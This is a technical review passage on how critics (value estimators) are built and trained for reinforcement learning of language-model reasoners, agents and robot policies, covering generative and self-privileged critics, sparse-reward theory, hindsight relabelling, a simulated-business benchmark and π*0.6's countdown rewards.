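To turn a language model into an ordinary critic, programmers replace its last layer, which predicts the next token, with one that outputs a single number. In GenAC (Generative Actor-Critic), which Shan and colleagues introduced in April 2026, the critic keeps its original last layer. It reads the problem and the partial solution, writes about 300 tokens of reasoning, and ends with a whole number from 0 to 10. Dividing by 10 gives the predicted value.

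The critic would need far too much compute to reason afresh at every token, so the program splits each response into segments at full stops and line breaks. It merges short pieces until each segment has at least 64 tokens, and the average is about 120. The critic gives each segment one score, which all its tokens share. The policy makes eight attempts at each problem, and their average reward already estimates the value of the bare problem, so the critic doesn't score it.

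The critic's prompt includes the policy's size, such as 8 billion parameters, and its recent average success rate, such as 0.29. It also instructs the critic to judge the problem's difficulty, infer the policy's abilities from what it has written, look for progress, errors or confusion, and estimate the chance of success. Shan and colleagues call this in-context conditioning. The success rate is a running average, so the prompt changes as the policy improves, whereas an ordinary critic can adapt to a changing policy only through updates to its weights.

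Shan and colleagues first trained the critic to imitate GPT-5, which wrote out its reasoning and a score for one partial solution to each of 12,800 problems. This stage mainly taught the critic to keep its reasoning to a steady, manageable length. Skipping it raised the critic's error after the next stage only from 0.051 to 0.056, but made the length of its reasoning fluctuate much more.

The next stage is reinforcement learning for the critic, with the policy frozen. If the critic predicts $v$ and the attempt ends with result $r$, the critic's reward is

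$$R_v = 1 - (r - v)^2$$

A response without a readable score earns 0. Suppose the critic gives a state 7 out of 10. If the attempt passes, the critic earns $1 - 0.3^2 = 0.91$, and if it fails, $1 - 0.7^2 = 0.51$. When the true chance of success is $p$, the average reward is

$$1 - p(1-p) - (v-p)^2$$

which is highest when $v = p$. For a state worth 0.6, a score of 7 earns 0.75 on average, a score of 6 earns 0.76, and a score of 10 earns only 0.60. Accurate scores therefore pay best in the long run, but the gap between a 6 and a 7 is just 0.01, while a single outcome moves the reward by 0.4. The critic needs many attempts to learn such fine distinctions. Its evidence is also the same as an ordinary critic's, one final result copied to every state in the attempt.

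In the last stage, the policy and the critic train together. PPO trains the policy on advantages based on the critic's scores, and the critic keeps learning from the policy's newest attempts with the same reward. Both use $\lambda = 1$, so the critic serves only as a baseline.

### Is one pass enough to compute a value?

Shan and colleagues argue that ordinary critics fail partly because some values are too hard to compute in one pass. A transformer, the type of network behind language models, has a fixed number of layers, and each layer processes the whole input in parallel. A longer problem increases the amount of computation in each layer but not the number of layers.

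Merrill and Sabharwal (2022) made this limit precise in *The Parallelism Tradeoff*. They proved that a transformer answering in one pass, with numerical precision that grows only logarithmically with input length, can solve only problems in the class TC⁰. Circuits of fixed depth and reasonable size can solve these problems using gates that check whether enough of their inputs are on. Most theorists believe that TC⁰ is smaller than P, the class of problems a computer can solve in a number of steps polynomial in the input length. According to *On the Expressive Power of Transformers* (2026), essentially all known results still tend to place transformers without written reasoning inside TC⁰.

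Feng and Zhong (2023), in *Rethinking Model-based, Policy-based, and Value-based Reinforcement Learning*, constructed a task in which the best policy is easy to compute but its value is not. Each state contains a logic circuit and the gate values found so far. The agent picks a gate, and if that gate's inputs are known, the environment fills in its value. The agent earns a reward if the output gate is 1. To act well, the agent only has to pick gates whose inputs are known. But predicting the reward at the start requires evaluating the whole circuit gate by gate, a P-complete problem and so one of the hardest in P. If TC⁰ is smaller than P, no network of fixed depth and reasonable size can compute that value for every circuit.

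A critic that writes out intermediate steps can evaluate a circuit one gate at a time, using the results it has already written. In *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought*, Merrill and Sabharwal (2023) proved that transformers with a slightly modified design can solve exactly the problems in P if they can write a polynomial number of tokens before answering.

The argument is sound for the circuit task, but it doesn't show that the value of a half-finished maths solution is equally hard to compute. Feng and Zhong's result concerns constructed tasks and the value under the best possible policy, while a PPO critic estimates the value under the current policy. Merrill and Sabharwal also point out that their limits apply to exact solutions of sufficiently large problems, and that a transformer may solve small cases easily. A critic needs only a decent approximation. There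 is still an informal reason to expect difficulty. The policy may write thousands of tokens before it answers, each depending on the ones before, and a one-pass critic has to predict the outcome without generating them.

The theory doesn't quite cover GenAC's critic either. In Merrill and Sabharwal's analysis, the extra power from reasoning depends on how the number of written steps grows with the input, and even logarithmic growth adds little. GenAC limits its critic's reasoning to 1,024 tokens, and this limit doesn't grow with the length of the solution. Shan and colleagues acknowledge this gap.

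The limited-depth argument also predicts the wrong pattern of errors. In the circuit task, the value is hardest to compute at the start and trivial at the end, when the critic can read the output gate's value. Yet Kazemnejad and colleagues found that PPO critics' errors grew as a solution went on. A maths critic has no answer key, so even a finished solution can be hard to judge, but limited depth alone doesn't explain why the errors would grow.

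SP3O provides the best evidence that limited expressiveness is not the whole cause. Li and colleagues kept a one-pass critic and changed only the number of states it trained on. With fewer states, both the critic and the policy improved. This changes the loss but cannot make the network more expressive, so ordinary training must have left the critic performing worse than a one-pass critic can.

### What reasoning added in practice

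Shan and colleagues tested the idea by training critics of different sizes to predict the values of one frozen 8-billion-parameter policy. Ordinary critics from 0.6 to 14 billion parameters all had similar errors, and the results at each size varied widely over ten training runs. Generative critics had lower errors at every size, with larger ones doing better, and their results varied much less between runs.

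The complexity argument predicts this result, but other explanations also fit. An ordinary critic has to learn its new output layer from scratch, while a generative critic gives its score in words and numbers, which it has already been trained to produce. Shan and colleagues report no test of a critic that gives its 0-to-10 score without reasoning first, which would separate the effect of the reasoning from that of the output format.

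They then tried both kinds of critic on problems unlike the ones used in training. The table shows mean squared error.

| Test problems | Ordinary critic | Generative critic | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same kind as in training | 0.0666 | 0.0531 | 20% |
| Easier maths (MATH500) | 0.1311 | 0.0796 | 39% |
| Harder maths (AIME 2024) | 0.0524 | 0.0249 | 53% |
| Science questions (GPQA) | 0.0583 | 0.0300 | 49% |

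The generative critic's lead is larger on unfamiliar problems, which matters because a policy's writing drifts from its starting point during training. The rows are hard to compare because the size of each error also depends on the problems. In Li and colleagues' tests, the same base model solved only about 7% of the AIME 2024 problems, so most states there probably have values near 0, and a critic that predicts low values would do well. Noise in the reference values also differs between rows. In the first row, each reference value comes from 16 continuations, and their noise adds about 0.016 to the squared error for a state worth 0.5 but almost nothing for a state worth 0. This may explain part of the larger percentage reduction on AIME.

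Credit assignment depends more on whether the critic can distinguish a good next step from a bad one. Shan and colleagues gave each critic several possible next segments and checked whether the segment it ranked highest was the one with the highest value over 32 continuations.

| Candidates | Guessing | Ordinary critic | Generative critic |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.500 | 0.604 | 0.711 |
| 4 | 0.250 | 0.388 | 0.492 |
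| 8 | 0.125 | 0.204 | 0.332 |

With eight candidates, the generative critic still fails to identify the best in two-thirds of cases. Some of these failures are probably near-ties that the noisy reference values ranked in the wrong order.

### Knowing the policy as well as the problem

GPT-5 is much better at mathematics than the 8-billion-parameter policy, but without further training it predicted the policy's success poorly. Its squared error was 0.129, compared with 0.051 for the trained generative critic and about 0.067 for the ordinary one. A strong model can correctly judge a half-finished solution to be right and still mispredict whether a weaker model will complete it.

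Including facts about the policy in the prompt helped GPT-5, whose error was 0.164 without them. The facts made less difference to the trained critic, whose error rose from 0.051 to 0.058 when Shan and colleagues removed them. That increase is still a third to a half of the trained critic's lead over the ordinary critic. The policy was frozen in these tests, so a trained critic could learn the policy's success rate from the data anyway. The tests don't show how much the prompt helps when the policy is changing, which is the case it is mainly meant for.

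In *V₀*, Zhang, Yao and colleagues (2026) describe a policy to their model by listing earlier problems and whether the policy solved each one, which is more informative than a single success rate. The model compares a new problem with that list and predicts the policy's chance of solving it, and it needs no retraining when the policy changes. During the first pass through the training problems, its AUC was between 0.88 and 0.89 for three policies, while an ordinary critic's was between 0.64 and 0.73. V₀ predicts only from the initial prompt, so its predictions can be used to set a baseline or decide how many attempts to give a problem, but not to assign credit within an attempt.

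Zhang and colleagues also found a shortcut that could affect any critic given this kind of information. If a record shows mostly successes, predicting success for every new problem lowers the loss, so the model may learn to predict from the record alone. They counter this by adding a loss that compares the predictions for a solved and an unsolved problem from the same policy's record. The record biases both predictions equally, so subtracting one from the other cancels the bias, and the model can lower this loss only by using the problems themselves.

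### Accuracy gained and computation spent

Shan and colleagues trained an 8-billion-parameter policy for 200 steps with each method. GenAC averaged 51.9% on six maths benchmarks, compared with 50.4% for VC-PPO, which uses a pretrained ordinary critic, and 50.2% for GRPO. Almost all the gain over VC-PPO came from AIME 2024 and AMC 2023, where GenAC led by about four points. On the other four benchmarks, the two methods were within 0.7 points of each other.

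The gap is small compared with the differences between training runs. Two further VC-PPO runs scored 51.2% and 50.9%, for an average of 50.85% across the three. GenAC had only one run, which scored about one point above that average and 0.7 points above the best VC-PPO run. Shan and colleagues report that GenAC's lead was growing in the second half of training, so a longer run might show a larger difference.

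GenAC also uses about 2.1 times as much computation as PPO. For every 120 tokens the policy generates, the critic processes those 120 and generates about 300 of its own, so it handles 3.5 times as many tokens as the policy generates. If generating or reading a token takes 2 units of computation and training on it takes 6, GRPO uses 10 units per policy token, PPO uses $10 + 8 = 18$, and GenAC uses $10 + 8 \times 3.5 = 38$. By the same method, Shan and colleagues estimate that VinePPO with four continuations per state uses 4.3 times as much computation as PPO.

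The methods were trained for the same number of steps, but GenAC's whole run, including preparing the critic, used about 4.5 times as much computation as GRPO's. Nobody has tested how well GRPO would perform with that much computation. Scoring 10 segments per long response instead of 33 would reduce GenAC's computation per step from 3.8 to 2.4 times GRPO's, but Shan and colleagues calculated this reduction without testing how scoring fewer segments would affect accuracy.

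### Showing the critic other attempts

The critic in πPPO predicts in one pass, like an ordinary critic, but receives more information as input. *Privy to the Foil* (Liang, Tang and colleagues, September 2026) calls this critic self-privileged. In machine learning, "privileged" information is available during training but not when the model is in use, and here it comes from the policy's own attempts.

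The policy makes eight attempts at each problem, and a checker marks them right or wrong. When the critic evaluates one attempt, the program adds two of the other seven to the critic's input, with their marks. It picks one correct attempt and one incorrect one if possible. If all seven are wrong, it also adds the true answer.

In one example, $x + y = 25$ and $xy = 126$, and the task is to find $|x - y|$. The correct reference attempt uses $(x-y)^2 = (x+y)^2 - 4xy$ and gets 11. The incorrect one subtracts $2xy$ instead of $4xy$ and gets $\sqrt{373}$. The attempt under evaluation instead solves a quadratic equation whose roots are 18 and 7. The critic can check that their difference matches the correct answer without solving the problem itself.

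Only the critic gets the extra text, and the critic isn't needed after training. The policy sees the problem and its own writing, both in training and in use. Giving the policy the extra text would train it on inputs it won't have later.

The critic also remains a valid baseline, because the policy produces the other attempts independently of the one being evaluated, so they don't depend on its next action. The program must therefore leave out the attempt being evaluated. If the critic were given that attempt's result, it would predict the result perfectly, every advantage would be zero, and the policy would learn nothing.

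Reading other attempts saves the critic computation. An ideal critic could solve the problem and simulate the policy, while a real one can compare the partial solution with a worked answer and a typical mistake. The method resembles GenAC in this respect, except that GenAC's critic does the computation by reasoning. Liang and colleagues describe the benefit as informational, arguing that other attempts can explain variation in the outcome that the state leaves open. This can't be right for a fixed policy. Given the state, the policy samples the rest of its attempt independently of the others, so its chance of success is the same whether or not the critic reads them. When the policy is changing, the other attempts also show what it is currently like, before the critic's weights have been updated to match.

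### How well the better-informed critic ranks states

Liang and colleagues checked the critics by running 256 continuations from each of seven points in responses to 128 training problems. An ordinary PPO critic's squared error generally grew along the response and reached about 0.15 at the last point, while the πPPO critic's error stayed fairly steady and ended at about 0.05.

The first ranking test compared the critic's values for two partial solutions, one from a successful attempt and one from a failed attempt. Near the end of the responses, the πPPO critic gave the one from the successful attempt the higher value about 94% of the time, compared with about 78% for the PPO critic. In a harder test, the critic had to find the most promising of several partial solutions to the same problem, all at a similar stage. After adjusting for guessing, accuracy at the last point was about 50% for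 πPPO and 15% for PPO.

These figures are the most favourable, because by the last point a response has often reached its answer, and the critic may only need to compare it with an answer marked correct. For credit assignment, it matters more whether the prediction rises and falls with the true value within a response. In the two kinds of reasoning step that make up about 90% of the responses, the correlation between predicted and measured changes in value was about 0.2 for πPPO and near zero for PPO. The extra information reduces value flattening but leaves most of the change in value within a response unexplained.

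The policies improved more than one might expect from that correlation. The table shows average accuracy on five maths benchmarks for policies of 4 and 8 billion parameters, grouped by the information the critic was given.

| Extra input to the critic | 4 billion | 8 billion |
|---|---|---|
| None (PPO) | 43.5% | 47.9% |
| True answer only | 45.6% | 48.5% |
| Two marked attempts, both right or both wrong where possible | 43.6% | 48.6% |
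| Same attempts as in πPPO, without marks | 44.1% | 48.8% |
| Full πPPO | 50.3% | 51.6% |

The best method without a critic, a variant of GRPO called DAPO, scored 46.2% and 49.3%. Only a small part of πPPO's gain comes from seeing the answer, and most of it depends on having a success and a failure side by side and knowing which is which. On two broader tests of science and general knowledge, πPPO led DAPO by only 0.2 points with the smaller policy and trailed GRPO by 0.3 with the larger.

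Better information can also make up for a smaller critic. The 4-billion-parameter policy reached 47.8% with a 0.6-billion-parameter critic, and the larger policy reached 49.9% with a 1.7-billion-parameter critic. Both beat DAPO. The small critics also explained more of the variance in real outcomes (0.66 and 0.63) than full-sized PPO critics did (0.45 and 0.56). This suggests that one-pass prediction can work even in a small network if the input already contains much of the work.

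πPPO needs no extra attempts beyond the eight it trains on, but the critic has to read up to 16,000 more tokens for each one. Neither πPPO nor GenAC has a published test on agents that take dozens of actions. An agent's attempt can exceed 100,000 tokens, so adding two more in full would roughly triple the critic's input. Successes may also be too rare to provide the contrast. If an agent passes 9% of the time, as Golubev and colleagues' untrained model did, and all tasks are equally hard, seven other attempts contain no success about 52% of the time. The program would then fall back on two failures and the true answer, and a software bug seldom has a single true answer to supply.

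## When successes are rare

At a success rate of 2%, a group of eight attempts contains no success 85% of the time, since $0.98^8 \approx 0.85$. GRPO then learns nothing from the group. A critic can also look accurate after learning very little, since predicting failure for every state gives an average squared error of only 0.02.

Suppose the agent finds the faulty function in 4% of its attempts, half of those attempts pass, and all other attempts fail. A critic that knew this would predict 0.5 once the agent had found the function and 0 if it never did, and its average error late in the attempts would be 0.01. Whether the agent has found the function is the only distinction that matters, but learning it lowers the error by just 0.01, and only 40 in every 1,000 attempts reach the state where the function has been found.

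Rarity and delay often occur together, but they are separate problems. An agent that guesses which of 50 files contains a bug, and is told immediately whether it was right, has no delay but succeeds only 2% of the time, so it has almost no evidence to learn from. An agent that takes 50 actions per attempt and passes half its attempts has a long delay, but over 99% of its groups of eight attempts contain both a pass and a failure. It has plenty of evidence but must work out how much each action contributed to the outcome.

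### A model that separates rarity from delay

Vastola and Rajan (2026), in *Spatial but Not Temporal Reward Sparsity Drives Slow Policy Learning*, study the two effects in a model simple enough to solve with equations. An agent chooses a sequence of velocities, its movements add up to a final position, and it earns a large reward only if that position is close to a target. Moving fast incurs a small penalty. Shrinking the target makes reward rarer, and splitting the movement into more steps makes the reward depend on a longer sequence of actions.

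When the target stays in one place, the speed of learning depends on how often the agent's random exploration hits it. Let $E$ be the squared distance between the target and the agent's average endpoint, measured in effective target widths, which combine the target's size with the agent's exploration noise. For an agent that starts far away, the learning time is roughly proportional to

$$\frac{e^{E/2}}{E}$$

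An agent that starts six widths away instead of three takes roughly 100,000 times as long to learn. Learning time also grows exponentially with the number of dimensions, because the endpoint has to be right in all of them at once. It does not grow with the number of steps if the starting endpoints are equally spread out.

Late reward has a milder effect. The reward for reaching the target depends only on the sum of the movements, so the agent first learns to reach it with uneven velocities and then evens them out to reduce the penalty. In this second phase, the error shrinks exponentially at a rate that doesn't depend on the number of steps.

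But the model leaves out the main reason delay makes learning harder in practice, which is that longer attempts make the gradient noisier, as Wei and colleagues found. Vastola and Rajan assume small updates averaged over very many attempts, so sampling noise disappears. They also omit value learning, because a critic used as a baseline doesn't change the average update. The model has no equivalent of a fatal mistake either, since a later movement can always make up for an earlier one.

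The result about rarity is more reliable, because averaging probably makes rare rewards look easier to learn from than they are. In the model, every update moves the agent slightly towards the target, while a real agent that has not yet hit the target usually gets no push towards it.

The slowdown is much less severe if the agent keeps hitting the target. When Vastola and Rajan matched the amount of exploration to the remaining distance, learning time grew with the cube of the starting distance, so doubling the distance took about eight times as much training. Varying the target between attempts had a similar effect. The agent's responses to the targets became exaggerated for a while, which spread out its endpoints and produced more hits.

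### Coverage

A critic has no direct evidence about states that never appear in its data. **Coverage** describes how well the data contain the states and actions that a good policy would encounter. Jia, Rakhlin and Xie (2025), in *Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?*, measure it with a ratio. Let $d^{\pi}(s,a)$ be the probability that policy $\pi$ reaches state $s$ and takes action $a$ there, and let $d^{\text{data}}(s,a)$ be the same probability for the policy that collected the data. The coverage coefficient is

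$$C = \max_{s,a} \frac{d^{\pi}(s,a)}{d^{\text{data}}(s,a)}$$

A lower $C$ is better, and $C$ is infinite if $\pi$ does something the data policy never does. Rare success in the data makes $C$ large. If 2% of the attempts in the data succeed and a good policy always succeeds, $C$ is at least 50, because the good policy reaches successful endings 50 times as often.

Comparing the probabilities of whole trajectories usually gives a far larger ratio. Suppose that at each of 50 steps the data policy goes left or right at random, both routes lead to the same next state, and the good policy always goes right. The good policy makes each right turn twice as often as the data policy, so $C = 2$. But it follows the all-right route $2^{50}$ (about $10^{15}$) times as often. A modest data set will contain each right turn many times but almost certainly not the whole route.

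### Labels for outcomes and labels for steps

An outcome label describes a whole trajectory, so learning from outcomes seems to require data that cover whole trajectories, while learning from labels on individual steps seems to require only a small $C$. Experiments have also favoured step labels. In *Let's Verify Step by Step* (2023), reward models had to pick the best of 500 maths solutions, and those trained on step labels did better than those trained on outcomes at every amount of data tested.

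Jia and colleagues prove that a small $C$ is enough for outcome labels too. Their method takes $n$ attempts, each labelled with its total reward, and fits a reward for every step so that the sum over each attempt comes as close as possible to the label. Let $H$ be the number of steps, $J(\pi)$ the true expected total reward of policy $\pi$, and $\hat{J}(\pi)$ its expected total under the fitted rewards. With probability at least $1-\delta$, every policy satisfies

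$$\left|\hat{J}(\pi) - J(\pi)\right| \;\lesssim\; H^{3/2}\sqrt{\frac{C\,\log(|\mathcal{R}|/\delta)}{n}}$$

Here $|\mathcal{R}|$ is the number of candidate reward functions, and $\lesssim$ hides a constant. Any algorithm that learns from a fixed data set with step rewards can use the fitted rewards instead. This adds an error the size of the bound, with $C$ taken for the worst-covered policy the algorithm might choose. The bound is useful only if $C$ is not too large. The theorem assumes that the attempts are independent and come from one policy, the candidates include the true reward function, and the total reward is a sum of step rewards that each depend only on the current state and action.

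A fitted function could give too much credit for the first half of an attempt and too little for the second, and still get the total right. Surprisingly, the proof limits the harm from such errors at states that the data policy visits often. Attempts reach such a state by different routes, but what happens next does not depend on the route. If the error before the state differed between routes, later errors could not cancel the difference every time, and some totals would be wrong. The error must therefore be nearly the same on every route into the state. As a result, the function still gets about the right total when a new policy joins old routes to different continuations.

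Learning from outcome labels can still take a lot of data. For a fixed error and fixed $C$, the data required by the bound grows as $H^3$, so going from 5 steps to 50 multiplies it by 1,000. The problem is bigger for language agents. Their state is usually the whole history, so no two routes lead to the same state, and Jia and colleagues point out that $C$ is then essentially the trajectory ratio when each token is an action. Learning from step labels depends on the same $C$, so neither kind of label comes with a useful guarantee. Jia and colleagues suggest that any gap between the two in experiments comes from the algorithms and not from the labels, but the theorem is not enough to establish this for language models.

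The theorem also concerns a fixed data set. Chen, Jia and colleagues (2025), in *Outcome-Based Online Reinforcement Learning*, study agents that collect their own data. Outcomes are again almost as good as step rewards if a single mixture of data could cover every policy the agent might try. Without relying on coverage, they construct two-step problems where the number of attempts needed grows with the square of the problem's dimension when learning from step rewards, but exponentially when learning from outcomes. Fitting the rewards first and exploring afterwards can also fail, because the agent may get stuck making attempts from which it learns nothing new.

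### Counting a failure as success at something else

If the agent never reaches its goal, the training program can change the goal afterwards. *Hindsight Experience Replay* (Andrychowicz, Wolski et al., 2017) gives the example of a hockey player whose shot misses the net on the right. The shot would have scored if the net had been further to the right, so the player can learn from it how to hit that spot.

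*Hindsight Experience Replay* demonstrates its method on a puzzle in which an agent flips one bit at a time to match a target row. The agent gets a reward of −1 for each step until the rows match. With 40 bits there are about a trillion possible rows, so random exploration will practically never find the right one. Suppose the agent in a 5-bit version starts at 00000, aims for 11111 and ends at 10100. **Hindsight experience replay** stores the attempt with its real target and again with 10100 as the target. In the relabelled copy, the last flip succeeds. The critic receives the target as part of its input, so it can learn from many such copies how to reach different rows, and eventually generalise to 11111. The same algorithm solved puzzles of up to 13 bits without relabelling and up to 50 bits with it.

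The method needs a goal that the program can determine from the state the agent reached. It also needs a learning algorithm that can use actions chosen for a different goal, so it can't be combined directly with PPO or GRPO. Relabelling also creates successes only in places the agent already goes. *Generalized Back-Stepping Experience Replay in Sparse-Reward Environments* (2024) notes that the chance that exploration reaches a goal falls exponentially with the goal's distance from the start.

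For language agents, a model has to identify what a failed attempt achieved. *AgentHER* (2026) accepts a new goal for the attempt only if the agent's observations support every factual claim in the goal and two language-model judges are confident that the attempt met it. This probably suits open-ended research better than bug fixing, where a patch that fails the tests seldom achieves another useful goal. *Off-Context GRPO* (2026) instead changes the prompt before the attempt to make success more likely, then corrects the update to fit the original prompt.

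### Pretraining on long, correct answers

Successes can also be rare for only one kind of attempt, such as long responses. In *S3AC* (Shen, Cheng and colleagues, 2026), only 5.0% of a 35-billion-parameter model's responses of more than 24,000 tokens were correct before training, compared with 61.8% after 1,600 training steps. A critic pretrained on the initial policy's attempts could therefore learn to treat length itself as a sign of failure. It would then undervalue the long responses that the policy was learning to produce.

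S3AC pretrains the critic on attempts pooled from policies of different strengths. The critic is supposed to estimate the current policy's chance of success, so attempts from stronger policies can make its predictions too optimistic. It keeps learning from fresh attempts once policy training begins, which can correct this.

The pooled data made the critic more accurate early in training, but the gap narrowed as the other critic adapted. The resulting policies averaged 80.78% and 79.86% on seven benchmarks. Coverage may not explain this small difference, because the pooled set also had five times as many attempts and nearly ten times as many tokens, and Shen and colleagues did not systematically measure variation between training runs.

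Shen and colleagues' other changes address a problem with the critic's new output layer. It had only 2,048 weights but accounted for over 99% of the squared size of the gradient in the first ten updates. Training programs usually scale down the whole gradient when it exceeds a size limit, so this layer's large gradient also shrank the updates to the rest of the network. They tried smaller starting weights and a higher limit, in two experiments with different data.

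| Setting | Early loss | Final loss | Updates shrunk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting weights with spread 0.01 | 0.72 | 0.24 | 26.3% |
| Spread about 0.0005 | 0.45 | 0.21 | 0.3% |
| All starting weights 0 | 0.47 | 0.22 | 2.0% |
| Gradient limit 1 | 0.38 | 0.20 | 99.7% |
| Gradient limit 10 | 0.38 | 0.20 | 12.5% |
| No limit | 0.39 | 0.20 | – |

Rewards are −1 and +1, so always predicting 0 would give a loss of 0.5. The critic with the largest starting weights started with a higher loss than that. Smaller starting weights clearly helped at the start. Raising the gradient limit made no visible difference to the loss.

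S3AC also uses the critic to choose problems, favouring those with an estimated success rate near 50%. With groups of eight attempts, it accepts a problem with an estimated success rate of 2% about 35% of the time. Choosing problems this way raised S3AC's average score from 79.0% to 80.5%. A strengthened version of GRPO scored 76.4%, so about a third of S3AC's lead came from problem selection. Shen and colleagues tested only single-response reasoning tasks. Each policy update took 27% to 40% longer than with GRPO.

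### Restarting from saved days in a simulated business

*Measuring and Teaching Language Model Agents to Act on Delayed Consequences* (Bansal, Schilbe and Barnes, 2026) introduces SMB Bench, a simulated produce wholesaler where a language agent does the buying for 90 days. Each morning the agent can query records, order stock and decide whether to cover shortfalls in customers' orders by buying the missing goods locally at about 2.5 times the wholesale price. Leaving customers short loses business later. In some versions, a customer whose deliveries are 10% short for three weeks cuts its orders by two-thirds. Only three of 16 leading models earned more on average than a simple fixed buying rule.

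To train a 27-billion-parameter model, Bansal and colleagues took archived runs by stronger models and picked a morning between days 60 and 85. They restored the simulator to that morning and had the model play out the rest of the quarter four times. A continuation earned 1 if it ended with more profit than the archived run, and 0 otherwise. They used no critic. Each advantage was the reward minus the group's average, divided by that average, so if only one continuation won, it got +3 and the other three got −1 each. Starting from saved mornings gave the model states that it might not have reached by itself, with far fewer decisions left before the result.

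Success was still rare at first. The model beat the archived run 8.3% of the time from 24 saved states on day 60. Adding formulas for hidden demand and advice from wholesalers to its prompt raised this to 37.5%. If every state were equally hard, that change would cut the share of four-run groups without a winner from 71% to 15%. In training, seven of the 16 groups had no winners and one had only winners, so half the groups provided no learning signal.

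Other sources of feedback worked worse. Rewarding individual restocking decisions improved the scores of those decisions but lowered profit over 90 days, because orders share delivery fees and cash. Bansal and colleagues also trained an older model to copy 65,235 tool calls from the 44 best runs, but it broke down early in 17 of 24 trials and never beat the archived run. When the reward was profit in dollars, a crashed continuation counted as a loss of $65,000, so the others from the same morning got large positive advantages even when they trailed the archived run by more than $3,000.

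The final test used a business that was not part of training. The trained and untrained models each ran it for 12 quarters with the same instructions.

| Measure | Untrained | Trained |
|---|---|---|
| Average profit per quarter | −$5,984 | −$4,495 |
| Withdrawals of shortfall cover per quarter | 5.8 | 1.0 |
| Quarters losing over $10,000 | 3 of 12 | 1 of 12 |
| Recognition that empty shelves hide demand | 84.7% | 85.6% |

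The gain of $1,489 has a standard error of $1,133, so it could easily be due to chance. On the business used for validation, the two models were within one standard error of each other, and the selection rule chose the untrained one. The change in behaviour is clearer. The trained model stuck to its decision to protect customers, though it was no better at recognising hidden demand.

That protection was expensive because the model held too little stock. It spent $11,868 a quarter on emergency purchases, compared with $4,190 for GPT-6 Astra, the best model on the benchmark. Bansal and colleagues attribute this partly to how the model stocked early in the quarter, a period it never trained on because its training always began on day 60 or later.

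## Robot critics trained on success or failure labels

Unlike the simulated business, a robot can't be reset to a saved state, so its critic has to learn from whole attempts, or episodes. A person who watches each episode typically gives it a single label, success or failure. *π∗0.6* (2025), an announcement by the robotics company Physical Intelligence, gives an example of the resulting credit problem. A robot grasps an espresso machine's portafilter (the handled basket that holds the coffee) at a bad angle, but the trouble appears only later, when it tries to fit the portafilter into the machine.

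The model in the announcement, π∗0.6, is a vision-language-action model, which takes camera images and a written instruction and outputs movements. Its training method, RECAP, relies on a critic.

### Turning the label into a countdown

Amin, Aniceto and colleagues (2025), in *π∗0.6*, derive a reward for every step from the episode's label:

$$r_t = \begin{cases} 0 & \text{at the last step of a success} \\ -C_{\text{fail}} & \text{at the last step of a failure} \\ -1 & \text{at every other step} \end{cases}$$

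Without a discount, the return from any step of a successful episode is minus the number of steps left. The penalty $C_{\text{fail}}$ is large enough that failed episodes always have much lower returns than successful ones.

Tasks differ in length, so the critic's targets are scaled to lie between −1 and 0. Suppose the longest episodes of a task last 1,000 steps and the penalty is also 1,000. One episode succeeds at step 400 and another fails at step 400. The targets for both episodes are divided by 1,000, and any result below −1 is raised to −1.

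| Steps taken | Return, success | Target, success | Return, failure | Target, failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −400 | −0.4 | −1,400 | −1 |
| 100 | −300 | −0.3 | −1,300 | −1 |
| 300 | −100 | −0.1 | −1,100 | −1 |
| 400 | 0 | 0 | −1,000 | −1 |

These are still Monte Carlo targets, but they change at every step of a successful episode, so a critic can't fit them by giving the whole episode one value. The countdown also makes demonstrations useful. RECAP first trains its critic on human demonstrations, most of which presumably succeed. The critic could fit those by always predicting 1 if rewards were 1 and 0, but the countdown makes it learn how far along each task is.

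### What the countdown assumes

The first assumption is that faster is better. Suppose a quick way of folding a shirt takes 200 steps and fails 10% of the time, while a careful way takes 500 steps and never fails. If the penalty for failure is $C_{\text{fail}}$, the quick way's average value is $-(200 + 0.1\,C_{\text{fail}})$ and the careful way's is $-500$, so the quick way scores higher unless the penalty exceeds 3,000. The penalty therefore determines how many extra steps are worth taking to avoid a failure. *Learning from Fleet Experience* (2026), which uses RECAP as a baseline in a study of 96 robots, sets the penalty separately for each task.

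Amin and colleagues want robots to work quickly, since a slow robot is of little use in a factory. Other critics don't predict the time left. *CaPtain* (2026) trains a robot critic directly on success and failure. The critic's inputs include the current step number, but the program holds that number fixed when it subtracts one prediction from another, so elapsed time alone doesn't change an action's credit. The critic's AUC was 0.907 on held-out episodes. *ValueFormer* (2026) bases its targets on the stage of the task instead of the number of steps left.

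The second assumption is that a failed episode is bad throughout. In the table, the state after 100 steps of the failed episode has a target of −1 even if the robot did everything right until step 350. These errors average out if similar states also occur in successful episodes, but robot data are expensive and some states will appear only in failures. *RePO-VLA* (2026) instead keeps some value for the early part of a failed episode. This value fades as $(1 - t/T)^3$, where $T$ is the episode's length, so 42% of the starting value remains a quarter of the way through and 12.5% remains halfway through. If a robot goes wrong and then recovers, the method assigns 0 to the actions that led to the error and 1 to the recovery. The curve is a guess about when failures usually begin, and it will be wrong for a robot that fumbles its first grasp.

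### Predicting a distribution instead of one number

Suppose a robot holds a portafilter at an awkward angle. Half the time it succeeds 200 steps later, with a return of −0.2 on the scaled range, and half the time it fails, with a return of −1. The mean is −0.6, the same value as a state from which the robot always succeeds in 600 steps, though neither outcome here has that return. Predicting a distribution can add information in this case because the return also depends on time. With rewards of only 1 and 0, it would add none, because the chance of success already determines the distribution.

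π∗0.6's critic divides the range of returns into 201 bins and outputs a probability for each. Its categorical loss is

$$\mathcal{L} = \text{average of } -\log p(b_t \mid o_t, \ell)$$

Here $b_t$ is the bin that contains the actual return from step $t$, $o_t$ is what the robot observes, and $\ell$ is the instruction. The loss is lowest when the predicted probabilities match how often each return occurs. For the awkward grasp, a critic that puts half its probability on each of the two correct bins has an average loss of 0.69. A critic that puts nearly all its probability on −0.6, the value squared error would have taught it to predict, has a very large loss.

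RECAP then averages the distribution back into a single value:

$$V(o_t, \ell) = \sum_b p(b \mid o_t, \ell)\, v(b)$$

where $v(b)$ is the return that bin $b$ stands for. The policy's training therefore uses −0.6 after all, and the distribution can help only by making the critic learn better. Whether it does is untested here. Amin, Aniceto and colleagues (2026), in the conference version of *π∗0.6*, list the bins among several practical choices that still need systematic study.

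The critic has 670 million parameters and starts from a pretrained vision-language model, which is smaller than the one in the policy but from the same family. To prevent overfitting, Amin and colleagues also train it on a small amount of image and text data from the web.

### From advantages to a better policy

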